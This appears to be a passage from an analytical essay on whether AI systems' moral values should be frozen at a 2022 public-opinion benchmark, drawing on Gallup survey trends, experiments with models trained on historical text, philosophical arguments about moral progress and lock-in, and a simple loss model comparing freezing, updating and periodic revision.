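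An AI system then goes through the centuries in order on three tasks. In the first, it has to match the values of each century as it arrives. In the second, it scores higher for matching later centuries, so it has to anticipate. In the third, its answers also retrain the simulated people, and the score depends on how close those people stay to the values in actual later texts. Qiu and colleagues compared updating the AI every century with extending past trends into the future. The table gives the best score for each approach, and scores in different rows aren't comparable.

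| Task | Update each century | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| Predict later values | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Influence people and be influenced | 38.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

The differences are small. Extrapolation didn't beat simple updating even at prediction, the task it was meant for. The more elaborate form of extrapolation came out slightly ahead in the third task, the one closest to the question of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

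None of these methods freezes the AI's values. Testing a freeze would require aligning the AI to the first century, leaving it there, and measuring how far it held back the simulated people in the third task. The result would reveal little about real societies, because it would depend on how heavily the researchers let the AI's answers retrain the simulated people. The models standing in for people also reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, as their makers found, which isn't surprising because they had all learned from modern text first. The scoring also treats whatever values came later as progress.

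### Models trained only on old text

Other researchers have trained models from scratch on old documents to avoid modern text. This is the closest anyone has come to building an AI with the values of the past, but modern information has been hard to keep out. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from documents published between 1700 and 1913. They had to remove library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes. They note that Talkie, a larger model whose text is meant to stop before 1931, can name the American president of 1936.

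Teaching such a model to hold a conversation brings in modern attitudes too, if a modern AI writes or grades the examples. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking every answer in their examples from the old documents, using almost no words that weren't in the source. A developer freezing values would have a harder job, because the system would need current knowledge with old values, and the newer text that supplies the knowledge also contains newer values.

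*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is the only direct comparison of moral attitudes. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were asked to complete sentences on 12 subjects, including contraception, the death penalty, married women's paid work and interracial marriage. Their completions expressed opposing views on 10 of the 12. Talkie's described interracial marriage as unsuccessful, on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

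That contrast is partly a product of the method. The researchers picked contested questions, some because opinion on them had changed a lot, and they made GPT-5.5 choose a side after it had often declined to. Talkie agreed with the majority in the earliest Gallup polls on five of the eight subjects they checked, hardly better than guessing. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in opinion after 1930. Still, a developer without surveys couldn't safely use old text instead.

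*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, raises the same doubt. Surviving texts are a biased sample of what people did, and a model of those texts may not capture how people thought.

Models trained on old text don't express old prejudices in every answer. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. One of them continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, while another continued a neutral opening for a news report with a birth notice. If a frozen system behaved like this, most users would seldom see its old values, and those who did would often be the people those values concerned.

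Yakura and colleagues also tested how people react to a machine with old values. They had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated on a 7-point scale how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. Talking to Talkie lowered their rating from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating barely changed among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

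The experiment didn't measure whether participants' own views on marriage or punishment changed. They also knew they were talking to a model of 1930. People using a frozen system would see an up-to-date product that knew today's news, so they would have less reason to attribute its opinions to its age.

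## A benchmark set in 2022 and the four years since

In May 2022, Americans were at least as accepting of gay relationships, unmarried sex and gambling as in any earlier Gallup poll, and more accepting than they are now. A developer who froze public values just before ChatGPT came out that November would have locked in near-peak acceptance on several moral questions.

### What the surveys of 2022 recorded

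Much of the benchmark would have come from Gallup's annual May poll, in which interviewers ask whether each behaviour on a list is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup's *Americans Say Birth Control, Divorce Most 'Morally Acceptable'* reports that in 2022, ten of the 19 behaviours were at their highest acceptance since Gallup began asking.

The General Social Survey would have been a weaker source than usual for a benchmark set in 2022. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, note that the pandemic forced the survey to replace in-person interviews with web questionnaires. The response rate fell from 60% in 2018 to 17% in 2021, and the people who answered may not have been typical.

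The 2022 and 2023 figures on moral questions in the table below are from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2023). The 2026 figures are from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) and its report on that year's poll.

| Share who say it is acceptable, or should be legal | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 92% | 88% | 83% |
| Divorce | 81% | 78% | 74% |
| Sex between an unmarried man and woman | 76% | 72% | 65% |
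| Gay or lesbian relations | 71% | 64% | 62% |
| Same-sex marriage (should be valid) | 71% | 71% | 65% |
| Gambling | 71% | 69% | 57% |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Marijuana (should be legal) | 68% | 70% | 64% (October 2025) |
| Research on stem cells from embryos | 63% | 63% | 59% |
| The death penalty | 55% | 60% | 52% |
| Abortion | 52% | 52% | 49% |
| Medical testing on animals | 52% | 48% | 45% |
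| Sex between teenagers | 46% | 43% | 35% |
| Changing one's gender | 46% (from 2021) | 43% | 38% |
| Cloning animals | 38% | 34% | 27% |

Gallup didn't ask about changing gender in 2022, so a developer would have had to use the 2021 figure.

The abortion figure shows how much the timing of a benchmark can matter. In 2021 Americans were almost evenly split, with 47% calling abortion acceptable and 46% calling it wrong. Interviewing for the 2022 figure began in May, on the day a news site published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court ruling that ended the national right to abortion. This time 52% called abortion acceptable and 38% called it wrong, the first time a majority had accepted it. The lead lasted but had narrowed to 49% against 41% by 2026.

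### How much of the fall is real

Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 points for questions it put to everyone, such as the one on same-sex marriage, and 5 points for the moral questions, each put to about 750 people. These margins account for Gallup's weighting, so they are wider than those for a simple random sample. The margins for a change between two such polls are roughly 6 and 7 points.

By that standard, the 6-point fall on same-sex marriage is borderline. The falls of 9 points on gay relations and 8 on changing gender are probably real. The falls of 11 to 14 points on gambling, unmarried sex, teenage sex, cloning animals and births outside marriage are almost certainly real. The changes on abortion, the death penalty, marijuana and stem cells could be due to chance.

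Comparing two single years also exaggerates the change if the first was unusually high. Average acceptance of gay relations fell from 69% in 2020–2022 to 63% in 2024–2026, a drop of about 5 points before rounding, compared with 9 in the single-year comparison. Average support for same-sex marriage went from 69% to 67%. The margin of error for the difference between three-year averages is about 4 points for gay relations and 3 for marriage, so only the fall on gay relations still looks real. A developer who used averages for the benchmark would have frozen values only slightly more accepting of gay people than today's.

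Most of the fall in acceptance of gay relations had happened by May 2023, when acceptance was down to 64%. ChatGPT had been available for less than six months by then, so it is an unlikely cause.

Some other falls are more recent. In the year to May 2026, acceptance of birth control, gambling, births outside marriage, teenage sex and cloning animals dropped by 6 to 9 points each, according to Gallup. Another poll or two would show whether that year's sample was unusual.

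Acceptance of everything in the table fell, which is odd. Democrats are more accepting than Republicans of abortion and gay relations, but Republicans are more accepting of the death penalty, fur and testing on animals. Acceptance of those last three fell too, though by only 3 points each for the death penalty and fur. It should have risen if the public had simply become more conservative.

A change in Gallup's methods doesn't explain this pattern either. Gallup adjusted its sample to match the balance between the parties in 2026 but not in 2023. If the earlier samples contained too many Democrats, the adjustment would have lowered acceptance of gay relations but raised acceptance of executions and fur.

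Americans may have become readier to call things wrong in general. Gallup's *Moral Issues* reports that a record 56% now rate the country's moral values as poor, up by at least 10 points in a year. People in that mood might answer almost any moral question more sternly. That is a guess, but if it is right, some of these changes could disappear when the mood passes.

### Republicans and everyone else

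Republicans account for most of the decline in support for same-sex marriage. Their support was 55% in both 2021 and 2022 and 37% in 2026, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*. They make up about three in ten of the people Gallup interviews, so an 18-point fall among them would lower the national figure by 5 or 6 points, about as much as it fell. Support among Democrats and independents has stayed largely stable, as Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) also found in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*.

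Republican acceptance of gay relations fell from 56% to 35%, according to figures in PJ Media's *Americans Are Pushing Back on Progressive Moral Norms* (2026). That drop accounts for about 6 of the 9 points lost nationally.

Results for one party rest on far fewer interviews, perhaps 250 for a moral question and 330 for the marriage question. A change among Republicans would need to be around 12 points on the first or 10 on the second to rule out chance. Both falls are much larger than that. The 12-point rise in Republican acceptance of divorce over the past year is only about that size, and since acceptance fell nationally, it is probably noise.

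The table shows where the parties stand now.

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 37% | 67% | 87% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are acceptable | 35% | 65% | 81% |
| Changing one's gender is acceptable | 5% | 42% | 60% |
| Marijuana should be legal (October 2025) | 40% | 66% | 85% |
| Immigration is a good thing | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| Immigration should decrease | 48% | 25% | 19% |

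Acceptance of changing gender is a partial exception to the pattern. It is now so low among Republicans that it cannot fall much further, and the latest decline came from Democrats, among whom acceptance dropped 11 points in a year. A change of that size in one party is just small enough to be due to chance.

Polls on marijuana are better evidence that Republicans really changed direction, because three pollsters found the same shift. National support for legalisation has hardly moved, but Good Authority's *Republicans are turning against legal marijuana* (2026) reports that Republican support in Gallup's polls rose from 29% in 2010 to 55% in 2023, then fell to 40% in 2025. In YouGov's polls it fell from 46% in 2022 to 35% in April 2026, and in Civiqs's from 48% to 39%.

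Civiqs has questioned nearly 350,000 people since 2017, enough to compare age groups within a party. Among Republicans under 35, net support for legal marijuana (the share in favour minus the share opposed) fell from 35 points in spring 2022 to 2 points in early 2026. Among Republicans over 50, it fell by only about 10 points. Young Republicans have moved much closer to older ones, so generational replacement would now change the party's view less.

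The same article reports that the share of Republicans who think women should return to their traditional roles rose by 15 points between May 2022 and November 2024. Jeffrey Jones of Gallup told Axios that the 2024 election campaign may have contributed to the fall in support for same-sex marriage. The campaign can't easily explain the fall in acceptance of gay relations, because most of that fall came earlier.

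### Immigration went the other way

According to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), opinion on immigration has swung much further since 2022 than opinion on same-sex marriage, and the public is now friendlier to immigration than it was then.

| Summer of | Decrease immigration | Keep the present level | Increase it | Immigration is a good thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 70% |
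| 2023 | 41% | 31% | 26% | 68% |
| 2024 | 55% | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| 2025 | 30% | 38% | 26% | 79% |
| 2026 | 29% | 35% | 31% | 73% |

In 2022, reducing immigration was the most common answer, although it didn't have a majority. It is now the least common. A system built to follow the most popular answer of 2022 would still recommend a cut, which fewer than a third of Americans now want.

Much of this swing probably reflects policy, as with questions on whether the government should spend more or less. A Republican president who promised to restrict immigration had replaced a Democrat, and Republicans moved most. The share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88% to 48% in one year, according to Mediaite's *Stunning New Poll Shows Support for Trump Immigration Crackdown Has Cratered*. Many of them probably thought the government had now done enough, since few can have become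 enthusiasts for immigration in that time.

Support for hiring "significantly more" border patrol agents has the same problem. Gallup's latest reading before the freeze date was from 2019, when 75% were in favour. In 2026 the public split 49% to 48%. Support for letting immigrants living in the country illegally become citizens if they met certain requirements fell less, from 81% in 2019 to 75% in 2026. That question describes a policy without comparing it with the present one, and it looks like the safer entry.

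### Who would want the values of 2022

On sexual morality and gay rights, a system frozen at 2022 would now reflect more accepting views than the public holds. People who welcomed the earlier shifts might therefore favour the freeze, to protect gains they think the country is losing, while people who regretted those shifts might prefer a system that keeps updating. If the freeze had been in 1990, each group would have had the other's preference.

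The practical effect is smaller than this suggests. A majority benchmark would give the same position on same-sex marriage whether the developer used the 71% from 2022 or the 65% from 2026. Medical testing on animals is the only question in the table where the larger side has changed, and only narrowly. A distribution benchmark would differ by several points on many questions, and by more if it recorded each party separately. Republican users would then be told, based on the 2022 figures, that most Republicans accept same-sex marriage, which is no longer true.

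Neither political side would get everything it wanted, either. Someone who wants less immigration and less acceptance of gay relationships would find the public of 2022 closer to their view on immigration but further from it on gay relationships.

In a retrospective test, the developers of 1960 or 1990 don't know which way opinion will move, whereas a developer who adopts a 2022 freeze now can see how it moved over the first four years. Critics could reasonably suspect that the results influenced the choice of date. The release of ChatGPT is an independent reason to choose 2022, which partly addresses that suspicion. Averaging the polls from 2020 to 2022 would address it a little more.

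It is unclear whether the recent falls will last. Support for same-sex marriage also dipped after 2003 and then recovered. But Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report that lawmakers in at least 11 states have introduced bills or resolutions calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, though most made little progress and about as many states have considered measures to protect it.

### Questions about AI that the benchmark would lack

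None of the 19 behaviours on Gallup's 2022 list involved AI, nor do any of the 20 on its 2026 list. By 2022, specialist surveys had begun to include questions about AI, such as whether it could deserve moral consideration, but few respondents had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

Suppose a married user asks a frozen system whether a romance with an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, is wrong. The system would have to choose the nearest recorded question. In 2022, 89% called extramarital affairs wrong, while 56% said the same of pornography. The system's answer could therefore be strict or fairly permissive, depending on a comparison that no member of the public had made.

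The moral standing of AI, meaning whether people owe anything to an AI system for its own sake, is harder still. In 2022, 85% thought cloning humans was wrong and 52% accepted medical testing on animals. Both results concern how people may create or use living things, so they help little in judging whether it could be wrong to delete a program.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, show how quickly a missing question can become prominent. The Miami Herald's *U.S. opinions on environment quality at all-time low* reports that 46% of Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres. About as many (44%) worried a great deal about climate change, and fewer did about air pollution (40%) or the extinction of plants and animals (37%). More than half of Democrats worried a great deal about data centres, compared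 with no more than 38% of Republicans.

A system with a 2022 benchmark could partly infer public opinion on data centres from older answers on water, energy and economic growth. But the party split would be harder to infer, because local residents of any party may object to a large building that uses a lot of power.

A developer could fill these gaps with surveys from 2026, but chatbots are most likely to have influenced people's answers to questions about chatbots. Someone who has discussed an AI system's feelings with that system may have been influenced by what it said about itself. A supporter of a values freeze would most want opinions from before ChatGPT on these questions, but these are also the questions on which the fewest people had opinions then.

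### Forecasting which majorities will reverse

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson have published forecasts for 102 moral opinions up to 2030. They use moral argument theory, which predicts that positions with better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty will gain support. If the theory works, a developer could use it to identify entries in a 2022 benchmark likely to lose majority support.

To measure each side's arguments, Strimling and colleagues showed people a moral question and a list of general reasons, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants ticked the reasons that could support their own answer and those the other side might give. For each reason about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtracted the share who ticked it for one side from the share who ticked it for the other. The average of these differences is the argument advantage, A, which runs from −1 to 1.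 The results were nearly the same for men and women, young and old, and supporters and opponents of a position.

If y₀ is the share who hold an opinion now, the forecast y for τ years later satisfies

ln(y / (1 − y)) = ln(y₀ / (1 − y₀)) + τ(α + βA)

where the researchers estimate α and β from past trends on many issues. The logarithms keep the forecast between 0% and 100%, so a view with 95% support can't gain another 10 points.

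They compared this method with two simpler ones. One extends the past trend on each question, and the other assumes that opinion won't change, as a values freeze in effect would. In a test on 63 questions, they predicted the General Social Survey's 2018 results from data ending two to eight years earlier. Extending trends was more accurate than assuming no change, and argument advantage was more accurate than either, clearly so for forecasts at least four years ahead.

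The first real test came with the 2021 survey, which repeated 60 of the 102 questions. According to the paper's discussion, as quoted by Ethical Psychology, opinion moved in the predicted direction on two-thirds of them, or three-quarters excluding issues linked to the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol. The researchers' own institute, the Institute for Futures Studies, said in *The triumph of secular individualism* that the model did "considerably better than all known methods". That is a strong claim, given that the model was compared with two simple alternatives.

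Two-thirds is better than chance, but the change in how the survey reached people makes the result hard to interpret. If people who fill in web questionnaires give more liberal answers than people who talk to an interviewer, a theory that mostly predicts liberal shifts would have looked right even if nobody had changed their mind.

Gallup's polls since 2022 are less encouraging for the theory, which predicts rising acceptance of gay relationships. If the odds of acceptance had kept nearly doubling every decade, as they did in the researchers' study of many countries, acceptance would have grown from 71% in 2022 to about 76% by 2026. Instead it fell to 62%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

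This doesn't refute the theory, because the forecasts concern questions in a different survey, and Strimling and colleagues expect political events to shift opinion temporarily before the arguments take effect. But temporary shifts could account for almost any result over four years, so the forecasts for 2030 will be a fairer test.

Attitudes to polygamy show what a forecast of reversal might look like and how uncertain it would be. In 2022, 75% of Americans called polygamy morally wrong and 23% called it acceptable, up from 11% in 2011. If that trend continued, acceptance would reach half in about 2037 on the logarithmic scale, or about 2047 on a straight line. Few developers would have marked a 75% majority as temporary, and so far they would have been right. In 2026 only 7% of Republicans, 17% of Democrats and 27% of independents accepted polygamy, which implies that national acceptance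 had fallen below 20%.

### Appiah's signs of a practice that later generations will condemn

In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, a 2010 Washington Post article, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice, based on the character of the debate about it rather than on polls. First, people have already heard the arguments against it, as they had heard the case against slavery for centuries. Second, its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral argument. Third, those who benefit from it avoid learning too much about it, as buyers of sugar and cotton avoided thinking about the people who grew them.

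Appiah named prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment. Factory farming fits his signs well. In extracts that appear in Kavvanah's *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010), Appiah pointed out that Jeremy Bentham was already arguing in the 18th century that what matters is whether animals can suffer, and that people who eat factory-farmed bacon rarely defend it on moral grounds. Sixteen years later, most Americans still accept raising animals for food. But Appiah gave no dates, and slavery continued long after the first arguments against it.

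He also warned that not every disputed practice ends up discredited. Many people once thought campaigners against alcohol were on the same path as campaigners against slavery, but Prohibition now looks like a mistake.

People on opposite sides of an issue can both argue that the signs support them. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* objects that abortion fits the signs perfectly yet isn't on Appiah's list. Supporters of abortion rights could answer that the second sign is missing because they offer a moral argument, about a woman's authority over her own body. An opponent may think that argument avoids the real question. Applying the signs requires judging which arguments count as moral, and people who disagree about abortion will often disagree about that too.

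The signs would also have missed the largest reversal since 1990. Many opponents of same-sex marriage said openly that gay sex was wrong, as most of the public then believed, and gave religious reasons. They didn't appeal to necessity or avoid the subject. The same was true of much of the opposition to interracial marriage in 1960.

Appiah's signs suit practices that people take part in and benefit from, such as eating cheap meat, because participants have a reason to avoid learning about them. Someone who disapproves of another couple's marriage gains little from disapproving and has nothing to avoid learning. A developer could reasonably use the signs to mark a 2022 entry on factory farming as doubtful, but they would help much less with entries on how other people live.

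## Whether past errors are a reason not to freeze at 2022

Appiah's signs are meant to predict which present practices later generations will condemn. A critic of the values freeze doesn't need to know which ones they are. If earlier benchmarks contained serious mistakes that few people noticed, a 2022 benchmark probably does too.

1. Benchmarks set in 1960 and 1990 would have contained serious moral errors.
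2. Most people at the time didn't recognise them as errors.
3. Nothing marks out the public of 2022 as different.
4. So a 2022 benchmark probably contains serious errors that most people don't recognise.

This isn't yet a reason against a freeze. A system that developers realigned to public opinion every year would make the same errors until the public noticed them. The critic also has to claim that later opinion would correct some of the errors, as it did with interracial marriage, without adding as many new ones.

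### Where the argument comes from

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the argument from past errors in *On Liberty* (1859). Every age has held opinions that later ages thought false or even absurd, so later ages will presumably reject some of ours. Mill still thought people could act on their opinions with some confidence, as long as everyone stayed free to argue against them. A values freeze meets only half of that condition, because the public could go on arguing but the result wouldn't change the system's values.

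In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied this worry to AI. He complained that people who proposed a few great moral principles for an AI never included an escape clause in case the principles were wrong. He proposed instead an AI that would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Part of the purpose was to discover in advance which normal practices people would later look back on with horror.

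Yudkowsky also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. But some of what he imagines for the future would horrify almost anyone now, and he leaves open whether somebody should check the outcome before the AI acts on it.

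Like a freeze, his proposal starts from the people alive when the AI is built. But it then extrapolates how their values would develop, while a benchmark keeps the answers they gave. Nobody knows how to do the extrapolation, so for now a developer can't choose his proposal.

The philosopher Evan Williams gives the fullest defence of the argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He argues that almost every other society has done serious wrong on a large scale without realising it. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people.

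On step 3, Williams suggests that a generation with no serious moral errors would probably have parents who made very few. The public of 2022 seems unlikely to pass that test, because many of its younger members had parents who were already adults in 1988, when few Americans supported same-sex marriage.

Williams also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of 15 independent moral claims, such as that the country's high rate of imprisonment is not a catastrophic wrong. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A benchmark has many more than 15 entries. If 100 independent entries are each 99% likely to be free of serious error, the chance that none contains a serious error is about 37%.

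Entries in a real benchmark aren't independent. Views on gay relationships, gay teachers and same-sex marriage tend to be right or wrong together, which makes a benchmark with no errors more likely than the multiplication implies. But Williams points out that some possible errors exclude each other, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is real. For example, a society may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both.

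This second argument is hard to reject, though it applies equally to a benchmark from 2026 or 2050. It gives a reason to expect errors, but the critic still needs the historical cases to argue that updating would remove them.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) raises the further danger that errors become permanent. In passages that Hanson (2022) quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could preserve its makers' values indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly and doesn't age. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants humanity to keep its options open as far as possible. His ideal is a "long reflection", perhaps centuries of safe and open debate before anyone does something irreversible.

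A values freeze could be much milder than the lock-in MacAskill fears. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that lock-in happens when an important feature of the long-term future goes from uncertain to largely settled. A five-year freeze that developers can cancel settles very little, but one that a world authority enforces with advanced AI might settle a great deal.

### Judging the past by present values

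In Step 1, the old majority views count as errors by the standards of people who hold the new ones. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a sceptic's objection that anyone who accepts the mainstream values of their own time will think them better than earlier values. A Spartan warrior or a Virginia slave owner would have said the same about theirs.

To make the disagreement more precise, Schwitzgebel imagines describing a culture's values with 26 numbers, each between −1 and +1. Racial equality might be +0.8 in one society and −0.3 in another. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, the numbers move at random, and the past looks wrong to us only because its values differ from ours. On the Arc of History Theory, the numbers tend to move, slowly and with setbacks, towards the values that are actually best.

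The best reply to the sceptic is probably Karnofsky's, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. By moral progress he means changes that the reader considers improvements, not just any changes. Someone who thinks the growing acceptance of gay people was a real improvement can expect more such improvements. Karnofsky accepts that he has no argument for someone who regards it as a random change.

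That is enough for most people in this debate. Few supporters of a 2022 freeze would defend the 1960 majority on interracial marriage, so they already accept step 1 for at least one case. They can't then reject that step when someone applies the argument to 2022.

But the sceptic can make the stronger point that the Random Walk Theory, if true, would be an argument for the freeze. If values wander at random, each decade will on average take the public further from what a person values now, so somebody who holds the values of 2022 would have good reason to want AI systems held to them.

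To decide between the theories, Schwitzgebel would look for values that societies rarely abandon once they reach them, and for trends that run the same way in many cultures over centuries. Opinion polls don't go back far enough for that. One of his readers points out that a random walk with momentum would also look like an arc for a while, and 60 years of rising approval for interracial marriage could be such a stretch. The 94-society study by Strimling and colleagues found that opinion on most issues kept moving in the same direction, which counts against pure randomness, but its data begin only in the 1980s.

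Even a steady trend in values might have nothing to do with moral truth. The philosopher Mike Huemer argues that the long movement away from slavery, torture and conquest shows people gradually discovering what is right. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees, arguing in *Testing Moral Progress* that a rational learner's opinions shouldn't follow a predictable trend, because someone who expects to be more convinced next year should be more convinced already. He also reports that nations adopt these values as they get richer, and thinks wealth explains the change much better than moral learning does.

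Hanson's point about learners is weaker when applied to a whole public. People come across a good argument at different times, and some never accept it but have children who do. That would produce a steady trend in the polls even if the argument were sound and everyone who accepted it did so for good reasons. The point about wealth is harder to answer, but values that change because of wealth aren't necessarily mistaken, since wealth may make it easier to treat other people decently.

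### Cases that critics chose because they moved

Discussions of this subject cite interracial marriage because approval of it rose by 90 points. Most opinions move far less, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how many entries in a 2022 benchmark will one day look wrong. A supporter of the freeze who opposes the death penalty could just as easily cite a benchmark from 1966, when more Americans opposed it than favoured it.

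The argument still holds because one serious error is enough to support it. A 1960 benchmark could have been right about nearly everything else and still have led to decades of bad advice for interracial couples. Choosing cases where public opinion changed can also hide errors, because it leaves out wrongs that most people still accept, possibly including factory farming.

The objection does lower the estimated harm of a freeze. If two or three entries in a hundred are seriously wrong, a developer could reasonably accept them for a few years to protect against something worse.

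### Change that makes values worse

Hanson thinks that much recent moral change is decay. In *Our Big Oops* he treats culture as evolving by natural selection, which works only if there are many different cultures, the bad ones fail, and neither customs nor circumstances change too fast. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones with harmful customs. Most have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then, in his view, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, and people admire activists for changing them.

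Hanson expects values to drift away from what keeps a society going, and gives falling fertility as his clearest example. *Beware Moral Fashion* compares this drift to fashion in clothes. Comfort and cost limit how far clothes can change, but he sees no similar limit on morals.

This is partly persuasive. Nothing guarantees that a newer value is better, and Hanson gives a reason why the usual corrections might have weakened. But he measures values by whether they help a culture survive, and a cruel custom can do that. MacAskill makes this objection in the book, writing that higher fertility or faster growth doesn't make a society morally superior. Hanson answers that a culture has to survive to achieve anything else. That shows survival is necessary, but it doesn't show that accepting interracial marriage was a mistake.

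His theory doesn't favour 2022 as a freeze date either. If values have been drifting for more than a century, they had already drifted a long way by 2022. Holding every AI system to one benchmark would also reduce the variety he thinks the world needs more of.

A supporter of the freeze can put the objection more simply. Values sometimes get worse, and a public about to become more tolerant of persecution would be better off with advisers that resist the change. People who regret the recent fall in acceptance of gay relationships may think something like this is already happening. The critic therefore has to show that corrections outnumber or outweigh changes for the worse, not just that opinion will change. Anyone who accepts the usual view that opinion improved on race, and on gay rights up to 2022, has some evidence that they did.

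### Errors that nobody can identify

A developer can't tell from the inductive argument which entry to change. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this by imagining that Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Making its values change at random would not have helped, because good new moral ideas are rare and most random changes would be foolish or meaningless.

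Caution about each entry doesn't solve the problem either. Williams notes that a country may be fighting too many foreign wars or failing to rescue people it ought to rescue, so neither intervening nor staying out is a safe default. He instead recommends preparing for unknown errors by encouraging research and debate that might reveal them and by keeping laws easy to change.

Williams illustrates the second point with the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent civil war. If enough states had ratified it, the amendment would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later changes on the subject. He thinks even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong, and should have refused to make their policy irrevocable.

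Past errors are a reason to have a way of replacing entries in a 2022 benchmark later, but they can't justify replacing any particular entry. They are therefore a strong objection to a permanent freeze and a fairly weak one to a temporary freeze.

### What earlier publics did not face

Supporters of the freeze can answer step 3 by granting that the benchmark contains serious errors and saying that 2022 is special because it was the last year in which the public formed its opinions without chatbots. This is a better answer than claiming that people were wiser in 2022.

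In the historical cases, people corrected their mistakes through arguments with one another, contact with people they had feared or disapproved of, and new generations that saw things differently. The critic assumes that this process will keep working. But people changed their minds about interracial marriage without talking every day to an AI product more persuasive than a champion debater. If AI systems come to supply much of the argument, a later change in opinion may no longer be evidence that people have corrected a mistake. A trend towards some view in 2040 might reflect good reasons, or it might reflect how a few companies trained their models.

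*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists value lock-in and "eroded epistemics" among its speculative hazards. In value lock-in, technology perpetuates a powerful group's values or society gets stuck in a bad state. In eroded epistemics, misinformation or highly persuasive AI makes people less rational. A freeze reduces exposure to eroded epistemics but brings some value lock-in.

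Freezing values at 2022 only partly reduces that exposure, because a system with fixed values can still mislead people about facts, and its influence would favour the opinions of 2022. But it would break the feedback loop between AI systems and public opinion, and it would stop a company or government from quietly adjusting a system's values and then citing the public's agreement as support.

### Comparing the losses

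Which danger is worse depends partly on how long the freeze lasts, as a simple calculation shows. Take one question on which the public of 2022 was wrong, and suppose that without any AI influence opinion would improve by g points a year. After t years a frozen system is gt points behind. Adding up the gap over a freeze of T years gives

loss from freezing = gT² / 2

Now suppose developers keep updating the system instead. There is a probability p that AI influence distorts public opinion by d points, early on and for good, and the updated system follows it. The expected loss is

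loss from updating = pdT

Both losses are measured in point-years. A point-year is one year spent one point away from the better view. The losses are equal when T = 2pd / g. A freeze shorter than this does better than updating, and a longer one does worse.

For illustration, let g be 1 point a year, close to the average speed Smith found for steady trends. Let d be 40 points, nearly as much as support for same-sex marriage rose between 1996 and 2022. The loss from freezing is then 12.5 point-years over five years and 1,250 over fifty.

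| Chance of distortion | Loss from updating over 5 years | Loss from updating over 50 years | Freeze does better if shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 100 | 4 years |
| 25% | 50 | 500 | 20 years |
| 75% | 150 | 1,500 | 60 years |

At a 25% chance of distortion, freezing produces a smaller loss than not freezing over five years (12.5 against 50) but a larger one over fifty (1,250 against 500). The five-year advantage depends on the distortion being large. If d were 10 points instead of 40, the two losses would be equal over five years.

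The result also depends on the distortion arriving early and then staying the same size. If it grew by k points a year, the loss from updating would be pkT² / 2, and freezing would be better whenever pk was greater than g, however long the freeze lasted. With a 25% chance of distortion, k would have to be more than 4 points a year, over twice the speed at which support for same-sex marriage rose.

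Most of the earlier objections amount to claims about g. If values change at random, or if Hanson is right about decay, then g is zero or negative and a freeze of any length is better. If the famous cases are unusual, g is positive for a few questions and close to zero for the rest. A system that updates its facts while keeping its values would also have a smaller g, because it could correct some entries without waiting for the public.

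The calculation favours the freeze in one respect, because it includes only the system's own distance from the better view. A frozen system that many people consult might also slow the public's progress towards that view.

### Adding periodic revision

Developers could freeze the benchmark for r years at a time and then replace it with current opinion, rather than keep one benchmark for fifty years or update it constantly. The system would never fall more than gr points behind, so the loss from missed improvements over T years would be grT / 2. Revising every five years would reduce the loss over fifty years from 1,250 point-years to 125.

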